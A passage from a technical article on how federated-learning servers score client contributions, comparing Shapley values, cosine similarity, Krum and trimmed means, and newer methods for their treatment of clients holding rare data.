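Training a separate model for every possible group is out of the question for most federations, so servers usually reuse the updates they already have, averaging those of each group and testing the result. Cheng and colleagues define the value of group $S$ in round $t$ as the reduction in validation loss, the error measure that training tries to lower:

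$$v_t(S) = L(\theta_t) - L\Bigl(\theta_t - \eta \sum_{i \in S} p_i g_i\Bigr)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current global model, $g_i$ is client $i$'s gradient (the direction in which its error rises fastest), $p_i$ is its aggregation weight and $\eta$ is the step size. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Yang, Jarin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this shortcut, in which the server computes the Shapley value either once, after training, or in every round.

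The shortcut measures how much a group's averaged update helps now instead of what the group could eventually learn. For a client with rare data, these two measures can have opposite signs. Let $x$ and $y$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the model has learned the common and the rare class, and let the loss be $0.9(1-x)^2 + 0.1(1-y)^2$. Training starts with both at 0. In the first round, A and B each raise $x$ by 0.5, and M raises $y$ by 0.5. The server averages the updates of each group with equal weights.

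| Group | Average change in $(x, y)$ | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, or A and B | (0.50, 0) | 0.675 |
| M | (0, 0.50) | 0.075 |
| M with either A or B | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.438 |
| All three | (0.33, 0.17) | 0.531 |

M adds 0.075 if it joins first, but subtracts 0.238 if it joins second and 0.144 if it joins last, so its Shapley value for the round is about −0.10. If every group trained to the end instead, M's value would be +0.10, as before. The value for the round is negative because M's update takes weight in the average away from the common class, which counts for nine times as much in the loss, and not because M's data has become harmful.

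If a free-rider took M's place and returned the model unchanged, it would score about −0.15, because its empty update would also dilute the average. A scheme that pays nothing for negative scores would pay neither M nor the free-rider.

The problem disappears in this example if each client keeps a weight of one third even when the server tests a smaller group, because no update then dilutes another. M scores +0.03, and A and B score 0.25 each. The formula above allows this, since $p_i$ does not have to depend on the group. But many implementations rescale the weights within each group to add up to one, as FedAvg does, so two servers could report Shapley values for the same round and disagree on whether M helped.

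### The argument that Shapley scores underrate Mavericks

*Is Shapley Value fair?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) argues that the Shapley value is unfair to clients it calls Mavericks, which hold most or all of the data in some class. It claims that a Maverick's score starts below an ordinary client's and later approaches it, and that clients with a lot of data receive too little credit throughout training.

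Both claims rest on a definition of fairness that uses dataset size as the yardstick. For client $k$ in round $t$, fairness is

$$U_k(t) = 1 - |q_k(t) - rc_k(t)|$$

where $q_k$ is the client's share of the data held by the clients selected in that round, and $rc_k$ is its share of their total score. A score is perfectly fair if it pays every client by the number of examples it holds.

The second claim largely follows from this definition. Extra data usually brings diminishing returns, so any score that measures improvement will give a very large client less than its share of the examples. The definition is also awkward for small specialists. It counts the small hospital in the ten-hospital federation as heavily overpaid, because the hospital's share of the total Shapley value far exceeds its share of the records. Huang and colleagues confine their theoretical results to Mavericks with at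 least an average amount of data, and their experiments concentrate on Mavericks with much more than that, so their argument does not cover the small hospital.

The proof starts from an influence index, a leave-one-out score based on loss:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(C_k) = L(\omega_t) - L(\omega_{t/k})$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the model that includes client $k$'s update and $\omega_{t/k}$ is the model without it. A client whose update lowers the loss has a negative index. If the loss is 0.5 with every client, 0.6 without an ordinary client and 0.9 without the Maverick, the ordinary client's index is −0.1 and the Maverick's is −0.4. The Maverick's index is lower because removing its update raises the loss more.

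Huang and colleagues treat a lower index as a smaller contribution. They derive that the loss is higher without the Maverick than without an ordinary client, conclude that the Maverick's index is lower, and call this unfair to the Maverick. But under their definition of the index, the inequality implies that the Maverick contributes more. Reversing the index's sign so that higher means better doesn't support their conclusion either, because the Maverick then scores higher than the ordinary client.

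The derivation of that inequality has its own sign problem. It compares how evenly two models spread their predictions over the classes, one model without an ordinary client and the other without the Maverick. The paper measures this with $\sum p \log p$, which it calls the entropy, although entropy is minus this sum. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. Without an ordinary client, the model still predicts all ten equally often, and the sum is −2.30. Without the Maverick, it predicts nine, and the sum is −2.20. The proof requires the first sum to be larger, but it is smaller. If the full model also predicts all ten classes equally often, the two sides of the inequality being proved are equal.

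The proof is meant to explain why the Maverick's leave-one-out score is low. Losing the Maverick may still harm the model more, since no other client has data for the missing class, but that would be a reason to expect a high score.

The step about large datasets relies on a doubtful approximation. For a client with half of the data or more, Huang and colleagues replace the model without that client by a multiple of the difference between the global model and the client's own, and they treat the result as close to random, with a high loss. For a client with exactly half the data, the correct expression is $2\omega_t - \omega_t^k$, which is the average of the other clients' models. Those clients started from the current global model and trained on real data, so their average is not random. A high loss without the large client would also again mean that the client matters.

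The last step carries the conclusion over from the influence index to the Shapley value. The difference between two clients' Shapley values has a simple form, in which both clients join the same groups of others:

$$\phi_M - \phi_A = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{A,M\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{M\}) - v(S \cup \{A\})\bigr]$$

In the three-client example with the mostly common test set, M scores 0.10 and A scores 0.45, a difference of −0.35. This difference is the sum of two comparisons, each weighted by half. When each client starts alone, M contributes 0.80 less than A, which gives −0.40. When each joins B, M contributes 0.10 more than A, which gives +0.05. With the half-and-half test set, the two weighted amounts are 0 and +0.25, so M scores 0.25 higher than A.

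Huang and colleagues divide the difference in a similar way and state that every part of it is negative. They argue that the part in which each client works alone is negative because a client with only one class has a higher loss. But a higher loss makes that part positive in their formula, while the parts based on the influence index are negative if their own inequality holds. Under either sign convention, working alone counts against the Maverick and joining others counts in its favour. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, which the proof does not establish.

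*Maverick Matters* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) presents the conclusion as a theorem and keeps the same step. It redefines a Maverick as a client that holds all of the rare class and an even share of the common ones, but its justification still refers to clients that own only one class.

### What the measured scores show

The failed proof doesn't settle whether Mavericks get low scores. In their 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues measured this in federations of 50 clients, where the server chose five at random each round. One Maverick held all the data for one class, and the other clients shared the remaining nine classes. On both Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10, the Maverick's Shapley score rose during training but stayed below the average of the selected clients until about round 160. Accuracy rose when the Maverick took part. With two or three Mavericks, their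 scores were close to average.

The researchers computed these scores only in rounds that included a Maverick. Random selection picks a given client in about one round in ten, so 200 rounds would give only about 20 measurements of a single Maverick.

The Shapley value should indeed give the Maverick a below-average score in this setting. Suppose, as in the three-client example, that a model masters any class that someone in the group holds. The test set has ten equally common classes, so the Maverick's value is 0.10. The other four clients split the remaining 0.90 and get 0.225 each, so the average across all five is 0.20. The study's scores were based on loss, so the exact numbers would differ, but a one-class client can fall below average even when every client is measured correctly. To argue that 0.10 is too little for the only client with trousers, one has to argue that recognising trousers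 matters more than its one-tenth share of the test set implies.

Huang and colleagues also report fairness for the whole system, averaged over clients and rounds. It rose from slightly below 0.8 to nearly 0.85, where 1 is ideal. In another of their experiments, the Maverick has five times as much data as each other client, or 56 per cent of the data in a round. If the same ratio applies here and the other four clients score equally, the Maverick's share of the total score rose from about 5 per cent to about 18 per cent. A fairness of 1 would require the Maverick to receive 56 per cent of the score, although it teaches the model one class in ten.

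On this reading, the late scores are higher than the idealised Shapley value of 10 per cent, and only the early scores are too low. The dilution in the worked example would produce this pattern, because a Maverick's large update reduces progress on nine classes when the model has not yet learned any of them.

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence of a real shortfall. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with five clients, one of which (the Maverick) held all the examples of one digit and an equal share of the other nine. The Maverick's idealised Shapley value is 0.28, which is 0.10 for its own digit plus a fifth of the remaining 0.90. The other clients should get 0.18 each. But under ordinary scoring, the Maverick's average reward was considerably lower than theirs. The test set cannot explain this, because the Maverick's data covered every digit the others' did and one more.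 The most likely cause is that the scores came from recombining updates in every round, a shortcut that avoids full retraining. Yang and colleagues did not compare the scores with those from full retraining, so this remains an inference.

### Scoring class by class

One remedy is to score each client separately on every class and then combine the scores. Yang and colleagues compute a Shapley value $\phi_i^c$ for client $i$ and class $c$, where $v$ is the model's accuracy on validation examples of that class. In the three-client example, A and B get 0.5 each for the common class, and M gets 1 for the rare one. Weighting the classes equally gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, the same scores as the half-and-half test set. They match because, by the linearity axiom, scoring by class with fixed weights is equivalent to choosing the mix of classes in the test set.

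Equal weights therefore make no difference if the test set is already balanced, as it is in most of these experiments. In the journal version of this work, Yang, Buyukates and Markopoulou (2025), in *Rewarding the Rare*, single out uniform class weights as the reason that existing scores undervalue rare-data clients. Their remedy is to give more weight to the classes on which the model does badly. In the 2024 version, the weight of class $c$ is

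$$\beta^c = \frac{\exp\bigl((1 - V^c)/T\bigr)}{\sum_{j} \exp\bigl((1 - V^{j})/T\bigr)}$$

where $V^c$ is the model's accuracy on the class and $T$ is a setting that controls how sharply the weights differ. Client $i$'s reward is $\sum_c \beta^c \phi_i^c$.

Suppose a model sorts data into ten classes, with an accuracy of 0 on the rare one and 0.9 on each of the others. If $T$ is 1, the rare class gets a weight of 0.21 instead of 0.10. A Maverick that holds only this class and works with four ordinary clients would rise from half the average score to just above it. Once the model is equally accurate on all ten classes, the weight falls back to 0.10, so the client whose data taught it the rare class earns less. A class can also stay difficult because its images are blurred or its labels unreliable, and the clients that hold it would then keep the higher rate. FedMS, a method for selecting clients,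 uses the same scores, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might pose as a Maverick to exploit it.

This approach still needs labelled validation examples of every class, which are hardest to find for rare classes. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* proposes CELM, which needs no validation data. It uses the logit, the raw score a classifier gives a class before converting scores into probabilities. For each client's model and each class, the server starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels over 200 steps to maximize that class's logit, with a small penalty for extreme pixel values. The logit should end up higher if the model has trained on many examples of the class than if it has seen few or none.

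The server then subtracts a baseline, the average logit that the previous global model reaches in the same exercise, and sets any negative result to zero. This gives a number $q_{i,c}$ for the evidence that client $i$ knows class $c$. With $K$ classes, the client's score is its average share of the evidence:

$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{q_{i,c}}{\sum_j q_{j,c}}$$

If A and B show equal evidence for the common class and only M shows any for the rare one, the scores are again 0.25 each for A and B and 0.50 for M. With CELM, the server examines each client's model before averaging, so M avoids the dilution that gave it a negative score in the worked example. CELM never compares the model with and without a client, so it is not a marginal-contribution score.

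CELM computes scores only in the first 5 per cent of rounds and then freezes them. Every client starts each round from the shared model, so after a while all the clients' models can recognise every class, and it is no longer possible to tell which client contributed what. During this early period, clients also keep their own final layer instead of receiving the shared one, which preserves the differences between their models.

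The study compared weighting clients' updates by these scores with weighting them equally, in federations of five clients that included clients with rare classes. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes tested | Equal weights | CELM weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | All, equally weighted | 84.8 | 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rare only | 81.8 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | All, equally weighted | 64.8 | 68.6 |
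| CIFAR-10 | Rare only | 40.0 | 61.2 |

The large gains on rare classes are good evidence that the scores identify the clients who hold data from those classes. They are less direct evidence about fair pay, since the weights that produce a good model are not necessarily fair payments. On real skin-lesion images from six clients, accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 61.3 to 70.2 per cent. The advantage nearly disappeared on a 47-class set of handwritten characters, where CELM beat equal weights by at most 0.4 points in most ways of dividing the data and tied in one.

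In the study's test with a free-rider and a Maverick in the same federation, CELM scored 1.00 on both image sets for ranking the free-rider below every other client, where chance is 0.5. A method that tests each client's model on validation data scored 0.67. The free-rider in this test is a client with a few classes that other clients already have in abundance. It may have done as much training as any other client, so the test shows that CELM can distinguish rare data from redundant data, but it does not show whether CELM can detect a client that did no work.

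The only thing CELM's server has to know about the classes is how many there are, which it can read off the model's final layer. It does not need to know what they represent, which ones are rare or how many examples each client holds. But it needs every client's individual model, which rules out secure aggregation. The study also assumes that no client is trying to corrupt the training, and a client whose model is overconfident can claim more than its share of the evidence.

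Equal weighting limits how much the method can credit a narrow specialist. In a federation of four ordinary clients and one Maverick with a single exclusive class out of ten, the Maverick would score 0.10 and each of the others 0.225, the same as under the idealised Shapley value. The Maverick would need three exclusive classes to score higher than the others. The method also detects rarity only when the labels distinguish the rare class. If the small hospital's rare disease is a form of pneumonia, and all ten hospitals record it as "pneumonia", CELM would treat its records as more data from a common class.

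## How scores based on agreement treat unusual clients

Marginal-contribution scores need validation data and, often, many tests of recombined models. A server can avoid both by scoring each client on how closely its update agrees with everyone else's. This assumes that honest, competent clients push the model in roughly the same direction, so that a client whose update differs greatly from the rest is probably careless, faulty or cheating, but a client with rare data also produces an update that differs greatly from the rest.

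### Cosine similarity to the average

The usual measure of agreement is the cosine similarity between client $i$'s update, $u_i$, and the combined update of all clients, $u_N$:

$$\psi_i = \cos(u_i, u_N) = \frac{u_i \cdot u_N}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_N\|}$$

Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, built an incentive scheme on this score. The server rescales every update to the same length, so a client with a slow computer isn't penalized for sending a short one. It keeps a moving average of each client's score and uses it to set the client's weight in the next aggregation and its reward. The reward is the combined update, with more of its smallest numbers set to zero for clients with lower scores.

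In the earlier example, clients A and B hold the same common class and only M holds the rare one. If A and B each send the update (1, 0) and M sends (0, 1), the average is (0.67, 0.33), so A and B score 0.89 each and M scores 0.45. If pay is proportional to score, A and B get 40 per cent each and M gets 20. B could leave without harming the model, yet it earns twice as much as M. M scores above zero only because the average includes its own update, which has no similarity to A's or B's.

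Adding redundant clients makes this worse. With nine clients like A, each of them scores 0.99 and M scores 0.11, so M gets about 1 per cent of the pay, even though its Shapley value would not change.

Xu and colleagues present $\psi_i$ as an approximation to a Shapley value that takes little computation. In that Shapley value, a group's value is the cosine similarity between its combined update and that of all clients. Computing the Shapley value exactly does not help M. The exact shares in the three-client example are again 40, 40 and 20 per cent, because a group's value still depends on its similarity to the combined update of all clients. Their bound on the approximation error requires each update to overlap with the combined one by some minimum amount. An update at right angles to the combined one, such as the one sent by the honest rare-disease hospital in the earlier table of four hospitals,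 fails this condition, and Xu and colleagues take the failure to mean that the update's quality is too low.

Using scores as weights adds a feedback loop. If the three clients start with equal weights and keep sending the same updates, and the server uses only the latest scores, M's weight falls from 33 per cent to 20, then 11, then 6. A moving average slows this decline but does not reverse it. The reward can also exclude what M contributed. At a 20 per cent share and the scheme's most restrictive setting, M would download only the larger of the two numbers in the combined update. That is the common-class part, so M would lose the rare-class part that it supplied. In a model with millions of parameters, the two parts would not separate as cleanly.

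The score works well when clients differ mainly in the quality of their labels, because a departure from the average is then a sign of bad data. Xu and colleagues gave five clients 600 handwritten digits each and randomly corrupted 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the labels for three of them. Those three scored 0.19, 0.09 and 0.04 on average, against 0.33 and 0.34 for the two with clean labels. The server withheld 35, 68 and 83 per cent of the update from the noisy clients and less than 4 per cent from the clean ones.

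The score also takes very little compute, and clients do not have to agree on a validation set. Cheng and colleagues found that cosine scoring of 1,000 clients took 1.8 seconds a round, while estimating their Shapley values by sampling took 24,000 seconds. This is a strong argument for using the score when clients are similar and there is no trusted test data.

The score's accuracy varies a great deal between datasets, however. Ukaye and colleagues compared the score with the accuracy each client reaches by training alone. Across five ways of dividing CIFAR-10 unevenly, the correlation was between 0.74 and 0.95. On CIFAR-100 it was between −0.07 and 0.56, and on handwriting divided by its natural sources it was 0.12. Standalone accuracy favours generalists over specialists, so one would expect a score based on agreement to do well on this measure.

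Averaging scores across rounds removes chance fluctuations, but it does not solve M's problem, because M differs from the average for the same reason in every round. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a variant that smooths cosine scores in this way and favours clients whose updates consistently match the global update.

*FAIR-BFL* (2022) uses the same measurement to reward some disagreement. The server sorts updates into clusters and treats clients in the same cluster as the global update as high contributors. It pays them in proportion to their cosine distance from the global update, so a client earns more as its update moves away from the consensus, until the update falls outside the cluster and the server treats the client as a low contributor.

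*Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (2023) goes further and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in different directions from the others'. A client that closely matches the rest scores near zero, because removing it would barely change the direction of the model's update. This would favour M, but also a free-rider that sends random numbers, since a long list of random numbers is almost at right angles to the other clients' updates. The method therefore adds a second measure, based on the model rebuilt without the client, which again requires validation data.

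### Krum and the trimmed mean

A server can also use agreement to decide which updates enter the model. Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction, and robust aggregation rules are designed to limit the damage it can do. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Krum, one of the best-known rules, in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). Their list of the causes of Byzantine failures includes "biases in local datasets" alongside software bugs and attacks. A hospital that treats only rare diseases has a biased dataset in the statistical sense, so from the start researchers framed the problem in a way that could classify such a hospital as faulty.

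Krum picks the update with the closest neighbours:

$$\text{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \arg\min_i \sum_{i \to j} \|x_i - x_j\|^2$$

The sum runs over the $n-q-2$ updates nearest to $x_i$, where $q$ is the number of Byzantine clients the server is designed to tolerate. The server uses the selected update and discards the others.

The trimmed mean works on one parameter at a time. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it for $m$ clients as

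$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

where $U_k$ contains the clients' values for parameter $k$ after the server has removed the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of them.

Suppose four clients with the common class send (1.0, 0), (1.1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (1.0, 0), and a fifth client, M, sends (0, 1). The server tolerates one Byzantine client, so for each client Krum adds up the squared distances to the two nearest updates. The lowest total is 0.01, for the two clients that sent (1.0, 0), while M's total is 3.81. To compute the trimmed mean, the server drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter.

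| Rule | Change in common-class parameter | Change in rare-class parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0 |

Both rules remove everything M contributed. They would do the same to an attacker that sent (0, 1), which is what they are for.

Yin and colleagues prove their guarantees assuming that all clients' data come from one distribution. Honest updates then differ only by sampling noise, which shrinks as clients collect more data, but M's update would stay just as far from the others however much data everyone collected. *SpectralKrum* (2025) makes the same point about Krum, whose guarantees depend on honest updates forming a tight cluster. It adds that, with non-IID data, honest clients' values for a single parameter may already vary almost enough for a rule to start discarding some of them.

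The harm can occur even without attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a minimal example in which about half the clients hold the number +1 and the others hold −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum returns +1 or −1 because it selects one client's value, and no client's value is close to the average.

They then trained a model with 20 honest clients on handwritten digits, making each digit rarer than the one before. When all clients had the same mix of digits, every rule they tested reached about 98 or 99 per cent accuracy. When the mixes differed, the plain average still reached 98.8 per cent, but Krum fell to 89.9 and the median of each parameter, the limiting case of the trimmed mean, fell to 80.4. On this dataset, an accuracy of nearly 90 per cent corresponds to learning the two or three most common digits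 and ignoring the rest.

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) found an even larger drop in accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10, again with no attackers. When clients sent a single gradient in each round, Krum and the median were not much better than random guessing, which gives 10 per cent accuracy. The plain average and the trimmed mean both stayed at around 80 per cent. A trimmed mean can therefore be much less damaging than Krum, though how much of a rare-data client's update is kept depends on how much the server trims.

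Free-riders can also exploit rules that reward typical updates by imitating those updates. In another experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, five of 25 clients copied one honest client's update. With non-IID data, accuracy dropped to 37.3 per cent under Krum, compared with 92.7 per cent under plain averaging. No test of the update could have exposed the copies, because the update came from real training. Copying does require access to the honest client's update, which an ordinary free-rider may not have.

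Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a fix called bucketing, which averages the updates in small random groups before applying Krum or another robust rule. With groups of size $s$, the expected squared distance between honest inputs falls by a factor of $s$, so the same client is less likely to be excluded repeatedly. But one bad client can spoil a whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs may rise by the same factor. Bucketing gives a rare-data client some influence over the model, but it doesn't give the server a score for setting that client's payment, because the rule is applied to random groups rather than individual clients.

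### The "Hero Penalty"

Cheng and colleagues use the term Hero Penalty for the tendency of such methods to suppress clients with rare data. They measured it by designating some clients as Heroes and checking whether each method's scores ranked the Heroes above the other honest clients. They ran this test on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, FEMNIST (handwritten characters) with 500, CheXpert (chest X-rays) with 100, and StackOverflow (text from the programmers' forum) with 1,000.

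Their measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen Hero scores higher than a randomly chosen other honest client, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST | CheXpert | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
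| Cosine similarity | 0.610 | 0.610 | – | 0.450 |
| Krum | – | 0.320 | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | – | – | 0.355 | – |
| Exact or sampled Shapley value | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| HGS-Shapley (their method) | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.965 |

On CheXpert there were ten Heroes and 90 other clients, which makes 900 pairs if all 90 were honest. Under the trimmed mean, the Hero ranked higher in only about 320 of them. If pay rises with the score, an AUROC below 0.5 means a Hero will usually earn less than an ordinary client, and a random ranking would treat Heroes better. AUROC does not measure how much less they would earn, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A server could not fix Krum by reversing its ranking, because on FEMNIST Krum also tended to rank attackers below honest clients (with an AUROC of 0.720 for detecting them), so a reversed ranking would pay the attackers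 too.

These figures are evidence for a Hero Penalty, but each of the two lowest comes from a single dataset. Cosine similarity was above chance on two of its three datasets, and its 0.450 on StackOverflow is only slightly below the 0.480 for giving everyone the same score. The trimmed mean figure is hard to interpret because the rule drops individual numbers and does not score clients. Cheng and colleagues list its attacker detection as not applicable in one table but as 0.745 in another.

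In a second set of results, where 30 per cent of clients were attackers, Krum and the trimmed mean assigned Heroes a value of 0.010, the same as equal pay, so these methods neither rewarded nor penalised Heroes for their rare data. Cosine similarity assigned them slightly more. The unit of these values is unclear, because equal pay is 0.010 on all three datasets. That is correct for 100 clients, but an equal share would be 0.002 for 500 clients and 0.001 for 1,000.

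Cheng and colleagues explain their choice of Heroes only for CheXpert, where each Hero had exclusive access to at least one condition found in under 1 per cent of cases. Taken literally, this requires at least ten different rare conditions among the dataset's 14 labels. On FEMNIST, the clients differ in handwriting style and no class is said to belong to one client, so it is unclear what would make a client a Hero. Exact Shapley values achieve a perfect AUROC on CIFAR-10, as they would if the Heroes were the clients with the highest Shapley values. In that case, the test would measure agreement with the Shapley value a second time and provide no separate evidence about rare data.

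The tables also appear to contain errors. Cosine similarity has the same three results on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST: a rank correlation with the Shapley value of 0.355, a mean error of 0.310 and a Hero AUROC of 0.610. The two experiments used different data and had 16 and 500 clients, so someone most likely copied the figures from one row to the other. If so, at most one of the two above-chance results for cosine similarity is reliable. In the attack tests, HGS-Shapley and a rival method each have the same detection scores and payments on StackOverflow as on FEMNIST.

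Two of the four authors work at FLock.io, and the paper cites earlier work on FLock, a decentralised training system, in arguing that platforms must justify each reward by a measured contribution. They have an interest in showing that existing scores fail and theirs succeeds. They promise to release their code and computed Shapley values, which would let others check the rankings and the repeated entries.

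### How HGS-Shapley pays Heroes

HGS-Shapley (Hierarchical Gradient-based Shapley) combines agreement with marginal contribution. The server compresses each update to 1,024 numbers, or 2,048 for text, using a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between updates. It then groups the $N$ clients by the similarity of their updates into about $\sqrt{N}$ clusters, so 100 clients form ten.

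Next, it estimates each cluster's Shapley value from 50 random joining orders, based on how much the cluster reduces the loss on the validation set. Each client keeps the same weight whichever clusters have joined, which avoids the dilution that gave M a negative score in the earlier example.

Finally, the server divides each cluster's value among its members. It computes the validation gradient $g_{\text{val}}$, the direction that matters for its own validation data, and each client's alignment with it, $s_i = g_i \cdot g_{\text{val}}$. Client $i$'s share of the cluster's value is

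$$w_i = \frac{\mathbb{1}(s_i > 0)\,\exp\bigl(s_i / (\tau \|g_{\text{val}}\|)\bigr)}{\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(s_j > 0)\,\exp\bigl(s_j / (\tau \|g_{\text{val}}\|)\bigr)}$$

where the sum covers the members of the cluster and $\mathbb{1}(s_i > 0)$ is 1 if the alignment is positive and 0 otherwise. Clients with zero or negative alignment get nothing. If no member of a cluster has positive alignment, the other clusters receive its value.

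The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the shares are. Cheng and colleagues set it to 0.05. If the validation gradient has length 1, a client whose alignment is 0.25 higher than another's then earns 148 times as much. Alignment also depends on the length of the update. If two members of a cluster send perfectly aligned updates of length 1.0 and 1.2, the second earns about 55 times as much as the first, even if they differ only in the speed of their computers.

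HGS-Shapley's rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those of the exact or sampled Shapley value. On CheXpert, scoring took 14 seconds a round, compared with more than five hours for the sampled Shapley value. When 30 per cent of the CheXpert clients swapped diagnostic labels, the trained model's AUROC was 0.84 with HGS-Shapley, 0.75 with the trimmed mean and 0.71 with Krum. One kind of attacker tried to pass for a Hero by exaggerating the part of its update that matched the validation gradient. HGS-Shapley detected this attacker with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.99 for the label-swappers.

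Cheng and colleagues prove that a Hero earns exponentially more than an average client in the same cluster, but in this proof they define a Hero as the better-aligned of the two. The theorem therefore shows that better-aligned clients earn more, but it doesn't show that clients with rare data are well aligned. Their experiments suggest that alignment does little to identify such clients. When all CheXpert clients were in one cluster, alignment alone determined each client's reward, and the Hero AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.650. With random clusters, it fell to 0.520. Most of the method's ability to recognise Heroes seems to come from grouping them apart from ordinary clients and testing what each group adds.

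The test of what each group adds depends on the validation set. If the set contains nine common cases for every rare one, and the validation gradient and both updates have length 1, M's alignment at the start of training is 0.11 and A's is 0.99. M passes the gate and receives its cluster's whole value if it is alone there, but almost nothing if it shares the cluster with A. If the set contains no rare cases, M's alignment is zero and it earns nothing, just like a free-rider that returns the model unchanged. The paper's proof that useless clients earn nothing groups updates at right angles to the validation gradient with noise and attacks.

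In the experiments, the server held 10 per cent of the data as a representative validation set. On CheXpert that is about 22,400 X-rays, including up to 224 for a condition just under the 1 per cent limit. The server therefore has examples of conditions that only a Hero is supposed to have. A real server would have to get them from the Hero or from outside the federation. Cheng and colleagues suggest generating synthetic examples where real ones are scarce, but leave the effect on the scores to future work. They did not test the scores with the rare conditions removed from the validation set, although that test would matter most to a hospital with a disease nobody else has recorded.

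Clustering also depends on clients having different mixes of data. When all clients had the same mix, the method's correlation with the Shapley value fell to 0.45, and Cheng and colleagues recommend paying everyone equally in that case. They suggest checking for this beforehand with a quick audit of clients' labels, although this requires clients to disclose something about their data.

### Private scores compared with cosine similarity

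Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, rules out most of these methods. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) introduces two scores for this setting and compares both scores and cosine similarity with Shapley rankings.

Their scores use the few models that a client can still build. Client $i$ knows the model before the round, $M_0$, and the model after it, $M$. It can also add its own update $U_i$ to the first or subtract it from the second. The Fair-Private score averages what the client adds on its own and what the federation loses without it:

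$$\alpha_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(M_0 + U_i) - v(M_0)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(M) - v(M - U_i)\bigr)$$

The server rescales these numbers so that they add up to $v(M)$. Each client still reports its own result and can lie about it. The Everybody-Else score removes the temptation to lie by computing each client's score from the others' reports. To score client $i$, every other client $j$ measures how well the federation does without $j$, and how much better the whole federation does than $j$ does alone. Client $i$ is part of the federation in both measurements, so the average of these reports gives some information about $i$.

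The Everybody-Else score does not distinguish sharply between clients that contribute different amounts. In an example from the paper, client A adds nothing to any group, B always adds 1 and C always adds 2, so their Shapley values are 0, 1 and 2. Their Everybody-Else scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25, which gives a pure free-rider a quarter of the total. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this in exchange for stopping clients from inflating their own scores. Clients can still lower one another's scores by under-reporting.

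The following table shows the percentage shares of the total for clients A, B and M from the earlier example under these scores.

| Score | A and B (each), 10% rare cases | M, 10% rare cases | A and B (each), 50% rare cases | M, 50% rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 45 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Fair-Private | 45 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Everybody-Else | 36 | 28 | 31 | 38 |
| Cosine similarity | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

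Cosine similarity gives M more than the Shapley value does when rare cases make up a tenth of the test set, and much less when they make up half of it. The cosine score is the same in both cases because it does not depend on what the model is for. Fair-Private matches the Shapley value here only because there are exactly two redundant clients. With nine redundant clients and a tenth of cases rare, Fair-Private would give M 2.4 per cent, while the Shapley value would give 10 per cent.

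Jaramillo Velez and colleagues ran their comparison on three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10, dividing the data unevenly among nine clients. The figures are average rank correlations with a Shapley value computed from each round's updates, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
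| Skin lesions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Tissue slides | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Both private scores also had correlations of at least 0.83 with the Shapley value from full retraining. That comparison did not include cosine similarity. The private scores and the Shapley value all need a shared test set, which here had the same number of examples of every class. Such a set raises the Shapley value of clients with rare classes, so some disagreement with cosine similarity was to be expected.

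The near-zero correlations probably make cosine similarity look worse than it is. The paper's formula compares each client's whole model with the whole global model, whereas Xu and colleagues compare updates. After one round, the models still consist mostly of their starting parameters. If those have a length of 100 and the updates a length of about 1, every client's cosine similarity will exceed 0.999, and the ranking will depend on tiny differences. On the skin lesion data, the correlation also had a variance of 0.67 over ten runs, so the average of zero combines runs in which the two rankings agreed strongly with others in which they were largely reversed.

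## How the stage of training changes who is paid

A cosine score compares a client's update with the average update, and both change as the model improves. A server that uses one pass mark throughout training may therefore pay honest clients in the first rounds and free-riders in the last.

### Why updates shrink

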